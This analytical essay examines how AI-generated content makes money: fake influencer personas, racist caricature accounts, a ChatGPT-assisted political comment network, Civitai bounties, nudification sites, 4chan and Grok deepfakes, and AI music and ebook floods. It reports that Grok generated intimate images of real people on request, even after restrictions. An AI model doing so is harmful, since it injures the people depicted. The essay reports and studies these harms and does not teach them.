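Over six days in December, one account showed its persona in bed with a lookalike of the pornographic actor Johnny Sins, then at a gym with Dwayne "The Rock" Johnson, and then with John Cena. The picture with Johnson got over 525,000 likes, and the set with Cena got several times as many. The account quickly gained hundreds of thousands of followers. The celebrities lowered the account's discovery cost in the entry condition, just as Elsa did for the makers of disturbing cartoons.

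A human model could pose nude, but she couldn't make Cena pose with her. The celebrities appear in these pictures without agreeing to it or being paid, and in the bedroom versions they appear to be having an affair. 404 Media points out that the bedroom pictures break two Instagram policies, because the celebrities haven't consented and the accounts don't disclose the use of AI. Customers may also be misled. Most of the accounts Indicator found did not say on Instagram that the women were synthetic, and they seemed to have worded their Fanvue profiles to obscure it.

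Human performers lose some of their audience. Elaina St James, who promotes her adult work on Instagram, told 404 Media in 2024 that her reach had fallen from 1–5 million views a month to less than 1 million, and had stayed there for ten months. She partly blames competition from AI accounts but says changes to Instagram's algorithm may also have contributed. To the extent that she is right, the AI personas were taking customers from an existing business and adding little that customers couldn't already buy.

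### Personas that imitate Black women

The persona who appeared with Cena had strikingly dark skin, which her account attributed to "South Sudan Genetics". She was part of a larger trend. The Namibian's *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation*, a reprint of the BBC's March 2026 report, describes 60 accounts, mostly on Instagram, that led viewers to paid sexual content elsewhere. The payment sites labelled the pictures as AI-generated, but the Instagram accounts did not. Some of the personas had skin darker than any real person's, and several accounts had captions about loving white men.

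Jeremy Carrasco, one of the analysts who worked with the BBC, says this fetish may have existed before but that AI "gives it new purchase". Such skin tones used to require animation or body paint. An avatar also faces no social consequences, so there is "no shame" to hold anyone back.

Black women have always been among the performers who sell sexual content, so customers who simply wanted to see them already had plenty of choice. AI personas removed two limits on what those customers could buy. No real woman had the personas' impossible skin colour, and many performers would have refused to play a racist caricature or charged more for it.

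The operators sometimes altered videos of real women anyway. One account, created in December, gained 3 million followers within weeks. Some of its videos came from Riya Ulan, a model in Malaysia. The operator put a dark-skinned face over hers and kept her movements, clothes and background. One of the altered videos got more than 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram, about 47 times as many as Ulan's original post. Ulan says she reported the account to both platforms several times without result. TikTok banned it after the BBC asked for comment.

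The account that used Ulan's non-sexual videos led viewers to pornography. Black Enterprise's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* describes a similar case from a Glamour UK investigation. Josephine, a 21-year-old TikTok creator in Sierra Leone, found an AI woman repeating a dance she had posted nearly four years earlier. The copy got far more views than the original, and Josephine got nothing.

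The accounts also harm Black women whose videos nobody copied. Angel Nulani, who also worked on the BBC investigation, calls the accounts racist and says they continue a long history of exploiting Black people. Houda Fonone, a Moroccan model, objects to the silky hair and flawless skin, which suggest that Black beauty is acceptable only once someone has "refined" it.

TikTok banned 20 of the accounts within days of hearing from the BBC, and nine of the Instagram accounts appear to be gone. Both companies later told Glamour that they had removed accounts too. None of this reporting includes the operators' income. Emily Hart's rate of one customer in 67,000 views would be a poor basis for estimating it, because a dance video with 208 million views across two platforms reaches many people who will never pay for pornography.

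### Personas with a single paying client

An operator can also make money from a persona that nobody notices, if a client pays for it. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (June 2025) described such a service in the Philippines and linked it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company. Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive* reports that the company had not yet responded to a request for comment.

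The operators first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then used it to generate large numbers of comments on each theme, most of them no longer than ten words, in English or a mixture of English and Tagalog. Most of the comments praised President Bongbong Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted them under videos from five channels that the operation ran, and other accounts posted them on Facebook under stories from real news organisations.

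The operators also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign. OpenAI believes these were for a current client and perhaps future ones, but doesn't identify any client.

The public took almost no interest in the network's thousands of comments. None that OpenAI found had as many as ten likes, replies or shares, and most had none. An operator who relied on ads or subscriptions would have earned nothing from them.

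If a client pays $1,000 a month and a worker on $2 an hour spends 100 hours on the campaign, the operator clears $800 whether or not anyone reads the comments. The operator needs only one client to break even. That client may never find out how badly the campaign is going, because the operator supplies the statistics and has good reason to report how many comments were posted rather than whether they changed anyone's mind.

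AI made this service cheaper but did not create it. Philippine politicians were hiring people to run fake accounts years before ChatGPT, so people were already willing to do this work, at a higher price. If the comments had worked, they would have harmed voters, who would have mistaken a paid campaign for public opinion. They mostly failed, so the client may have been the one most clearly harmed.

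Public relations firms can use the same method on journalists. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that Movchan Agency had invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces, who pitched stories about its clients. The journalists pay nothing, and real publicists are easy to hire, but an invented publicist has the advantage of being replaceable, because a journalist who has learned to delete emails from one name may still open a message from another.

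### The failures nobody interviews

Sam tried an Indian woman, some generic models, a conservative nurse and a liberal with a nose ring, and one persona, Emily Hart, made money. That is far better than the one in 31 that an operator on his wage would need, but it probably overstates how often personas succeed, because Dickson found Sam through Emily Hart's success. Wired would have had no reason to investigate a student whose personas had all failed.

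Larger surveys have a milder version of this problem. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, who listed about 900 AI-generated accounts for 404 Media's 2024 investigation, began after coming across one while using Instagram. The feed recommends accounts that are already doing well, so those are the ones people come across. His list shows that many people were trying this business, but not how many gave up within weeks because they had few followers.

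Data on human influencers suggest that top earners can be a misleading guide to typical incomes. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) estimated the TikTok income of foreigners who post favourably about China, using rates of 50 cents to $1 per thousand views. The most successful made $62,000 to $125,000 a month, around 155 times the median of about $400 to $800. Even the median overstates typical earnings, because the calculation left out accounts that didn't meet TikTok's requirements for payment. These were real people earning from views, so the exact ratio may not apply to AI personas on Fanvue, but incomes there probably vary widely too.

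Some reported successes may not have happened. In *No one actually likes AI influencers*, Broderick (2026) traces a claim about Juanito Bravo, an AI persona who resembles the cartoon character Johnny Bravo and appeared on TikTok in October 2026. Several X users said the persona had made $13,700 from one clip within two days. Broderick could find no source for the number. One person who spread it admitted, in a post he later deleted, that he had done so only to earn money from X's payment programme.

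Juanito Bravo's biggest video has reached 20 million views, which would be worth $10,000 to $20,000 at 50 cents to $1 per thousand. The $13,700 figure is therefore plausible, but anyone could have arrived at it by multiplying views by a typical rate, without knowing whether TikTok had paid anything. People who sell courses on making AI personas also benefit from stories of such earnings.

Reporters may also miss some of the most profitable personas. An operator making good money from stolen videos or undisclosed AI has reason to avoid publicity, since several of the accounts described here disappeared soon after a journalist asked about them. Sam had less to lose, because Instagram had removed Emily Hart two months before Wired published his story.

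## What happens when the audience is a single customer?

Emily Hart needed a few hundred customers and the comment network in the Philippines needed one client with a budget, but a picture made to order needs only one buyer paying a small amount. If it costs 5 cents to generate and the buyer pays 31 cents, that sale covers the cost of production, even if nobody else shares the buyer's taste. Sellers of custom fetish videos often relied on later buyers to recover part of the cost, but at these prices they wouldn't have to.

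But a buyer who can get a picture this cheaply may not need a seller at all. Making it yourself takes some learning at the start and then a small cost each time:

own cost per item = k/n + c

Here k is the value of the time spent learning the software, n is the number of items the person will make, and c is the cost of making each one. Suppose learning takes two hours, which the buyer values at $40 in total, each picture then costs 31 cents to make, and a seller would charge $6. Learning is cheaper than buying only for someone who wants eight or more pictures. A website that requires no skill reduces k to almost nothing, so even the first picture is cheaper to make than to commission.

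The website's owner gains the customers that the seller of pictures loses. Suppose the site costs $2,000 a month to run and keeps $8 a month from each subscriber. It breaks even at 250 subscribers, far more buyers than it takes to cover the cost of one picture, but each subscriber can want something different. A tool like this can therefore make money from many niches with one member each.

### Paid requests on Civitai

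Civitai, a website where people share AI image generators and the pictures they make with them, had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. Users can post a "bounty", a paid request that others compete to fulfil. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 84.1% had been awarded, so most requesters received an entry they were willing to pay for.

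Requesters paid little, an average of $6.00 for requests with adult content and $5.30 for the rest. The standard deviations were about $10, larger than the averages, so a few large payments probably pulled the averages up. Payments totaled about $27,300 over fifteen and a half months, so someone who won every bounty on the site would have made about $1,760 a month. The true total is probably higher, because comments suggest that some requesters paid extra entrants unofficially.

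Winning a $6 bounty might suit someone like Sam, since it equals six hours' pay at the student wage he reported. But bounties are contests, and if five people enter, they earn an average of $1.20 each. Civitai takes less risk because it sells the currency that requesters pay with, at 1,000 units to the dollar.

About twice as many bounties were for LoRAs (2,984) as for images (1,475). LoRAs are small add-on files that enable an image generator to reproduce a particular character, person, pose or style. Somebody who commissions one can make hundreds of pictures without going back to the person who made it, rather than paying for each new picture.

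Other people can use the add-on too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted 34,439 downloadable models labeled "Celebrity" on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total. That is an average of about 435 each, which means many of these tools found an audience that a single picture might never have had. The label was applied loosely, though, and one of the people it covered had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

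Judging by the example images that requesters attached, 43% of the bounties were not safe for work, a category that on Civitai includes graphic violence as well as nudity. The share rises to 48% when Ghosh and colleagues also count requests whose wording asked for adult content. The share grew and passed half of each week's requests by September 2024. Another 30% of bounties were for fictional characters, and many of those requests would harm nobody.

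Customers requested real people in 323 bounties, and 289 of those targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, about 0.5% of all the bounties. That is weak evidence of a large trade in commissioned sexual fakes on Civitai. The site banned requests for real people in August 2024 but didn't catch them all. The count of openly sexual requests may understate the harm, though, because a customer can ask for an add-on of a fully clothed actress and make sexual pictures with it in private.

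The most active fifth of requesters posted about half of all bounties and 56% of the bounties for real people. A maker who finds one of these regulars may get repeat business, but regulars also have the most to gain from learning to do the work themselves.

### What nudification tools charge

Nudification tools, which produce fake sexual images of real people, are the clearest case of a business that sells customers the means to make content themselves. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 such websites. Nineteen were fully automated, and their cheapest paid plans cost an average of 31 cents per image, ranging from 6 cents to $1. On the remaining site, human "experts" used AI tools on the customer's behalf and charged $20, about 65 times that average.

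Two years later, prices were much the same. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) surveyed 181 sites and found typical prices of 10 to 50 cents per image, or $10 to $20 for a month's subscription. New users usually got one to five free images. Tech Policy Press' *New study examines features and policies for 29 AI undressing apps* likewise reports that 26 of the 29 apps offered a free trial or a free tier.

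An operator can give away samples like this only if they are very cheap to produce. If an image costs a cent to generate, five free images for each of 100 visitors cost the operator $5, which one $10 subscription covers. The same 500 images from the human experts, at $20 each, would be worth $10,000.

Operators also have a cheap way to find customers. Eight of the sites in Gibson and colleagues' sample had affiliate programmes, which pay outsiders a commission for bringing in paying users. The six that published their terms offered between 25% and 50% of the revenue. Unlike most discovery costs, operators owe a commission only when a customer pays.

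Affiliates have a reason to advertise wherever likely customers gather. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found links to 54 commercial nudification tools in six Reddit communities about adult AI content. Some operators also buy ads. Indicator, in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), reported finding more than 25,000 ads for these tools on Meta's platforms that year.

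Operators don't need new software for each niche. ISD found that many apparently separate sites shared an owner, who aimed them at customers with different sexual orientations, tastes or languages. One operator ran two similar sites and three promotional accounts on X for different audiences. As with video accounts, several sites can share one set-up cost, and the operator still has the others if one disappears.

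Some tool makers sell to other businesses. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied let customers resell their software under another name, for $20 to $299 a month. A similar trade exists on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, where *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made adult content. 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025, and some offered to train a custom model for the buyer. More than half of the sellers mentioned OnlyFans and about a quarter mentioned Fanvue, so many of their customers probably planned to sell pictures themselves. These freelancers get paid even if their customers' personas attract no subscribers.

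### What the tools earn

Nobody outside these businesses has seen full accounts, so the estimates depend on what researchers counted. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 websites for Indicator and produced what may be the first estimate of their turnover. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives Indicator's figure as over $36 million. That is more than 1,300 times the amount Ghosh and colleagues traced through Civitai's bounties, though the figures cover different products and probably different periods.

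ISD found a site whose operator claimed to have paid affiliates over $2.6 million, at up to 40% of revenue. If that is true, the customers those affiliates referred spent over $6.5 million, and more still if some affiliates received less than 40%. But the operator published the claim to recruit affiliates, and so had a reason to exaggerate.

Phone apps bring in more money, but much of it may have nothing to do with nudification. *Broken Promises*, from the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found 64 apps in the Apple and Google stores in January 2026 that could undress a woman in a photo or show her in very little clothing. They had 705 million downloads and lifetime revenue of $117 million, or about 17 cents per download. Many were general video generators or face-swapping apps, and their customers may have paid for unrelated uses, such as animating a photo of a pet. Apple and Google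 take up to 30% of what customers spend inside an app, so their share could be as much as $35 million.

Store ads and search suggestions also sometimes led people straight to these apps, according to an April follow-up announced in Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that the apps in that search had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. The January and April lists contained different apps, so the change in revenue doesn't measure growth. By June, ISD's searches no longer turned up such apps in either store.

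The websites show signs of crowding. ISD cites a 2023 investigation in which Graphika, a social network analysis company, found that the trade had already moved from custom work on small forums to automated businesses. Graphika counted 34 providers with 24 million visitors in a month, or about 706,000 each. ISD's 181 sites had 40.1 million a month, or about 222,000 each. Demand therefore seems to have grown more slowly than the number of sellers, as it did in self-published fiction. But ISD may have searched more widely, and its list included general face-swapping and image-editing sites.

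Traffic estimates depend heavily on the definition used. The ten busiest sites in ISD's survey received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, while Indicator's ten leading nudification sites received just over 10 million in October 2025. Multiplying visits by a typical price could therefore produce revenue estimates that differ fivefold, even before making any assumption about how many visitors pay.

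### Fakes of people who aren't famous

A fake sexual picture of a film star may interest thousands of strangers, while a fake of a former classmate may interest only one person who knew her. Suppose a convincing fake used to take ten hours of skilled work worth $200. At 50 cents a copy, the film star's picture would have needed 400 buyers, which it might have found, but the classmate's would have needed somebody willing to pay the full $200. If the cost falls to 31 cents, one mildly interested person is enough. Cheaper production should therefore shift the choice of victims from celebrities towards private individuals.

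The best evidence for such a shift comes from the anonymous message board 4chan. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from the site's board for adult requests over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of them videos. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies.

Users of the board ask for fakes and other users make them, usually for free. Of 16,876 requests, about three quarters were for people who weren't celebrities. Fakes of these private individuals had little appeal beyond the person who asked, and they rarely left the thread where they first appeared, while fakes of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads. That fits a fall in the break-even audience, since makers were now producing pictures that perhaps one person wanted.

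Cui and colleagues also point out that older tools needed many photographs of the target, which are easy to find for an actress and harder to find for a neighbour. Newer tools can work from a single picture, so AI has made private people easier to target by a wider margin than famous ones. Videos, which have only recently become easy to make, targeted non-celebrities slightly more often than still images did (60.3% against 53.5%).

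Differences between the sites could explain much of the gap. A major source of the earlier evidence was a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, so it would have shown very few private individuals however cheap production became. Creators there also chose what to publish and wanted it to sell, whereas on 4chan the requesters choose the target. People may have wanted fakes of their acquaintances all along, in places where researchers weren't looking. A study of one site under the same rules before and after the software improved would be better evidence, but Cui and colleagues had no earlier data from the 4chan board.

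Makers' preferences affect the numbers too. Some of the most active makers on 4chan refused requests for celebrities, and some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. The software that sorted the targets was also imperfect, and classified 88% of 100 test images correctly.

Most of these makers earned nothing directly. Cui and colleagues identified 61 regular makers with recognisable usernames, who posted about a fifth of all the fakes. The busiest posted 780 in 41 days. At the Civitai average of $6 each, those would have earned $4,680. Some makers seem to have worked for admiration, since other users call them "wizards". Others gave out contact details for private commissions, which suggests they used the free pictures as advertising.

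The researchers could match only 22.6% of requests to an answer, though they think more were answered. That leaves up to 13,000 requests in six weeks from people who didn't get a free fake. Links to ready-made nudification sites circulate on the same board, so some of those people probably became paying customers. It is less clear why the rest didn't spend 31 cents. They may not have known how, or they may have been afraid to leave a record of the payment.

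Some requesters wanted other people to see the result. ISD found some on 4chan who hoped to get a teacher fired or to humiliate a woman in front of her friends. The maker still has only one customer in these cases, but the content can harm the woman more if her colleagues or friends see it than if thousands of strangers do.

Some of the victims are children. According to Medeiros and colleagues, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received over 30,000 reports in 2025 about users who tried to generate sexual images of children. The figure counts reports of attempts rather than finished images or sales, and it is unclear whether money changed hands. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported that students used nudification tools to make sexual images of classmates. In some of those cases, the tool's operator may have collected a fee even if nobody sold the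 images.

### Grok and the price of a subscription

Users on X can ask for an edited picture by replying to somebody's post and tagging Grok, the chatbot built into the site. Grok posts the result publicly in the same thread. The requester doesn't have to find a seller or a separate place to publish the picture. The woman in the picture may well see it.

In the weeks after Grok gained image editing in December 2025, users generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group cited by Cui and colleagues. That is over 270,000 a day, while Civitai's users posted about ten bounties a day at $5 or $6 each. X is a far bigger site, so price can explain only part of the difference.

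X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and announced technical restrictions on 14 January. ISD counted over 428,000 posts from November to the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance. Most appeared between late December and 11 January, but there were still over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March. The decline began at about the time X started charging, which suggests that some people weren't willing to pay. But news coverage peaked in the same weeks, and some users may have given up because Grok had begun to refuse requests.

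Grok still sometimes produced intimate pictures of real people on request, although ISD thought it had stopped. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined what Grok posted between 19 February and 27 March. Among 50,041 public conversations in which Grok generated an image, the study confirmed 1,526 where a user had asked for an intimate picture of a real person and received one. That is 3.05%, or 2.94% without the 57 requests from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

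As on Civitai, a small group accounted for much of the demand. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the roughly one-fifth who had more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total. The nine most active users averaged about 34 pictures each in the sample alone. At 31 cents a picture, 34 would cost $10.54 on a nudification site, so heavy users have good reason to prefer a subscription.

Grok's users apparently chose private targets less often than 4chan's users did, which suggests that a low price isn't enough to turn people towards such targets.

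| Setting | Who chose the target | Cost to the requester | Targets who were not public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies | Mostly the maker, often under a celebrities-only rule | Varied | 4.7% |
| 4chan, fakes posted | Requesters and makers | Usually free | 55.8% |
| 4chan, requests | Requesters | Usually free | 74.8% |
| Grok on X | Requesters | A subscription | 22.7% |

The Grok figure is unreliable because the software's labels for people's public roles matched those of human reviewers only 52% of the time. The software also put content creators, another 25.1% of targets, in a separate category. Fontana and colleagues think the true share of private individuals may be higher. Even so, the difference supports the view that the setting matters as well as the cost. X is full of photographs of famous people that users can reply to, while a 4chan user has to supply a picture.

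Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which Lefkowitz argues that X made money by charging for the feature without dealing with the underlying risk. The amount is unknown because subscribers also pay for other things. X gets the same fee whether a subscriber asks Grok to check a fact or to undress a stranger in a photo, and it doesn't have to find a buyer for either result.

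## Does the extra content find an audience, and who keeps the money?

X can charge for Grok whether or not anyone looks at the pictures, but an operator who earns money from ads or sales needs an audience. If cheap production crowds the market, AI should make up a much bigger share of what people publish than of what they watch, hear or read. Nobody has measured both shares for shocking video, but there are figures for music and books.

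### Songs that mostly bots play

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has used software to detect fully AI-generated songs since the start of 2025. At that time it received about 10,000 a day, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, which on peak days was more than half of all uploads. Yet AI songs account for only 1–3% of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, which Wendel (2026) wrote for Deezer. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, usually because bots played the songs. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives 8% as the fraudulent share for the whole catalogue.

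If AI songs get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, real listening to AI songs makes up 0.3% of all streams.

That comparison is a little unfair to AI music. Uploads are all new, while streams cover decades of recorded music, so new songs by humans also have to compete with older ones. Deezer leaves AI songs out of its recommendations, which must reduce how often people hear them. It also sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

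AI music reaches many people in small amounts. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the roughly 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one AI song in their playlists. Of the streaming users surveyed, 74% thought they had none. But one song in a playlist of several hundred adds very little to AI's share of listening.

Bots let a song earn money without an audience. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists by their share of total streams. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for 100 million streams, or 1 cent each. If bots add 2 million streams and nobody catches them, the rate falls to 0.98 cents. The fraudster collects about $19,600, all of which would otherwise have gone to real musicians.

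Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it detects. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI songs that fraudsters had used, along with any that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deezer says people upload AI songs mainly to commit fraud, so the number of uploads is a poor measure of unmet demand.

### Books that a few people read

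Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that Amazon listed about 100,000 new ebooks a month in 2022 and more than 300,000 by late 2025. According to FlowingData, Amazon disputes this growth but won't share its own figures.

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales data for most of these books, so they used the number of readers who had rated each one. The average number of ratings per book fell for books released after late 2022. The 100 most popular new books in each category and month did about as well as before, while the next thousand did better than similarly ranked books had in the past. With three times as many new books, the 500th-best can improve even if the typical book gets worse.

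They later ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 titles. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) quotes their finding that the share of new books with detected AI use rose from roughly zero in 2022 to 30% in 2023 and over 60% during 2025. Most of these books had very few readers, though the gap between them and human-written books narrowed.

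The revised paper estimates that AI books raised consumer surplus by 7% in 2025. The January version had suggested a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. Neither estimate subtracts any harm the books do.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had sales data for 14,419 self-published novels. Books in which detection software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The sample left out books that rarely sold, so the typical AI novel probably sells worse than these figures suggest.

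In seven of the eight genres, revenue per book also fell for novels with no detected AI text, which suggests that AI books took some customers from human authors. The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. AI books arrived latest in that genre and were least common there, which fits the idea that they crowd out other books. But genres differ in many ways, and the study can't rule out other causes.

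A few AI books made a lot of money. One author name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon took its share.

### Why a nearly unread book can still pay

Reimers and Waldfogel also found 36 authors who had published nothing before 2024 and already had at least 50 books each in the eight subcategories they examined. One had 456 books, which had received 37 ratings in total. The other authors' books had no ratings.

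In older sales data that Reimers and Waldfogel used to check their method, a book with one rating had typically sold about 30 copies. If the 37 ratings were for 37 different books, and the unrated books sold nothing, this author sold around 1,200 copies. At $2 a copy, that is about $2,300, or $5 per title.

At $5 a book, an author who spends 20 hours on each one earns 25 cents an hour. But one company that Reimers and Waldfogel mention advertises a finished book in under 30 minutes. At that speed, $5 a book is about $10 an hour, ten times what Sam said student jobs paid in northern India.

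Small niches may be profitable even if average readership is low. A book that takes half an hour to make may need only a dozen buyers, too few to notice in figures for the whole market. A book on a rare subject may even be easier to find than another romance, because a search for that subject returns fewer results.

Like Demand Media, though, the newcomers seem mostly to choose subjects that already have visible demand rather than rare ones. The company that promises a book in 30 minutes recommends romance and thrillers, on the grounds that their readers are loyal. The number of new titles grew especially fast in categories such as travel, sports and self-help. The better books just below the top 100 are the best sign that cheap production gives readers something new, but neither study reports how many of them are transgressive.

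### How much do the slop channels earn?

AI content gets much more exposure on a feed, where software chooses what plays next. For its *AI Slop Report*, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and recorded the first 500 Shorts (short vertical videos) it was shown. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI-generated. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that Kapwing later got a figure of 59% from 10,742 TikTok videos.

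A new account has no viewing history, so these figures reflect what a platform tries out on new users. Regular users may see much less of this content. The YouTube test also used only one account, and another might have been shown a different mix.

Kapwing also looked for AI channels among the 100 most popular in every country. Of these 15,000 channels, 278 showed only AI slop, according to *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025). Together, the 278 had over 63 billion views and were estimated to earn about $117 million a year, an average of $420,000 each.

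Kapwing based that income figure on estimates from Social Blade, not on data from channel owners or platforms. Social Blade is a website that multiplies a channel's views by a range of typical advertising rates, and Kapwing used the midpoint. The biggest channel, Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per thousand views. Kapwing says only that such channels may be making millions "if they're monetizing their views". Fairplay's figure of more than $4.25 million for children's AI channels is so close to the estimate for this one channel that it may come from the same calculation.

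Actual payments could be far lower. YouTube pays much less for Shorts than for long videos, and advertisers generally pay less to reach viewers in India than in the United States. At an illustrative 5 cents per thousand views, the monkey channel's 2.07 billion views would be worth about $104,000. McClure (2026), in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, notes that YouTube can also refuse to pay an AI channel anything. Mendez (2026), in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*, reports that YouTube is also changing how it counts views.

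The earnings of Garilao, the student in the Philippines who makes AI cat videos, provide a rough check. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* reports that his channel had nearly 500 million total views and made $9,000 in its best month. At $2 per thousand, those views would be worth almost $1 million. Earning that much would take him more than nine years, even if every month matched his best. Still, $9,000 was more than he expected to make in a year at an entry-level job after graduating.

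Even if the estimates are right, the money is concentrated. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports Kapwing's estimate that the top ten channels earn $33.6 million, 29% of the total for all 278. All 278 were already among the most popular in their countries, so the figures leave out everyone who tried and failed.

### Making 50 videos a week

Interviews and observation give a better idea of what ordinary operators do. A study in *AI & Society* by Jiaru Tang, Xiaoting Yu, Patrik Wikström and Kylie Pappalardo draws on ethnographic research in China between 2023 and 2025, with access to creators who usually hide their identities. *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says a typical creator could produce more than 50 videos a week. Some creators reported earning AUD 2,700 to AUD 7,000 a month,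 very roughly US$1,800 to US$4,600.

Someone who made 50 videos a week and earned in that range would average AUD 12 to AUD 32 a video, too little to justify much care over each one. Like other operators who search by trial and error, the creators made templates from formats that had already gone viral and dropped the ones that failed.

An ethnography is good at showing how the work gets done, but it can't say what share of operators earn a living.

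Some of the best-paid creators also teach. *'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) describes Xiaonan, who began making AI videos after an internet company laid him off. During a live-streamed tutorial with more than 1,000 viewers, he said his six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers, had earned him over $5,500 in July 2024, or about $900 an account. He also charged for access to a chat group and sold classes with two partners.

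Tang and Wikström don't say how much the teaching brought in. If 30 of the 1,000 viewers had paid $50 each, he would have made $1,500 from one broadcast, more than a month's income from one of his accounts. Like other course sellers, he had a reason to exaggerate his TikTok earnings.

Xiaonan's students included housewives, unemployed people and college students. Teaching them creates competitors, but this hurts him less than it would someone who relied on videos alone, because he can sell a lesson on the next format when one becomes crowded.

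### Who gets paid when a video fails

Most of the other businesses involved also get paid whether or not a particular operator succeeds. Platforms can sell ads beside videos whose makers haven't qualified for a share of the revenue. Tool makers charge for generating a video even if nobody watches it. It is hard to tell how much tool makers earn from slop, since the same subscription might pay for other work, such as a school project.

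Subscription sites take a share of each sale, so they need operators to find some customers, but they don't need any one operator to find many. Suppose a site hosts 1,000 AI personas, each with ten subscribers who pay $10 a month. If the site keeps 20%, it takes in $20,000 a month and each operator gets $80. The Emily Hart account would have earned more than most on such a site, but the site can do well from tiny niches that earn their operators very little.

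This example uses invented figures to show how ad money might be divided. A thousand people try to make AI videos on some theme. Each spends $100 on tools, and 200 also buy a $50 course. Advertisers spend $100,000 on the videos, and the platform keeps 45%.

| | Money in | Money out to the others | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $100,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| Tool makers | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |
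| Course sellers | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |
| The 1,000 operators | $55,000 | $110,000 | −$55,000 |

The platform and the tool makers have to pay for computers, so not all of their revenue is profit. The operators lose an average of $55 each, before counting their time. If the top 50 take 80% of the operators' income, they average $880 each, and the other 950 average less than $12.

### Why the supply doesn't dry up

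Operators who lose money usually quit, but videos on a theme like this will keep appearing if enough new operators replace them. The number active at any time is the number who start each month multiplied by the average number of months they last. If 20 start every month and quit after five months on average, about 100 will be active, even if nearly all of them lose money.

Newcomers decide whether to try a theme based on what they expect to earn. Suppose a try costs $60, a success brings in $2,000, and one newcomer in 100 succeeds. The average newcomer loses $40. Someone who has just watched a tutorial and thinks the odds are one in ten expects to gain $140, and will probably try.

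Course sellers encourage these hopes. Columbia SIPA's *“AI Slop” and the Information Ecosystem* summarises research by Koebler on "hustle bros" who recruit and train newcomers to make content for Western audiences, especially Americans, because advertisers pay more to reach them. The platforms' payment schemes also encourage people to make this content. The journalist Max Read told PBS that slop makers tend to be entrepreneurs in low- and middle-income countries taking up an offer from Facebook or TikTok.

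Some evidence suggests that many people try AI once and don't persist. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors after their first novel with substantial AI text, and only 385 released another one within a year. Some of the rest may have switched to a new pen name, published a book that wasn't in the sample, or not had a full year yet.

Low earnings don't drive everyone out. One creator told Tang and Wikström that some creators also drove for Uber or sold things in the street. A stay-at-home mother found the work more pleasant than delivering food. Someone with another income can keep posting for $50 a month, and a hobbyist will do it for nothing.

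People who quit leave their videos online. If 20 newcomers a month each make 50 videos before quitting, they add 1,000 videos a month. Unless the platform removes them, as Deezer now does with unplayed AI songs, viewers can keep finding them for years.

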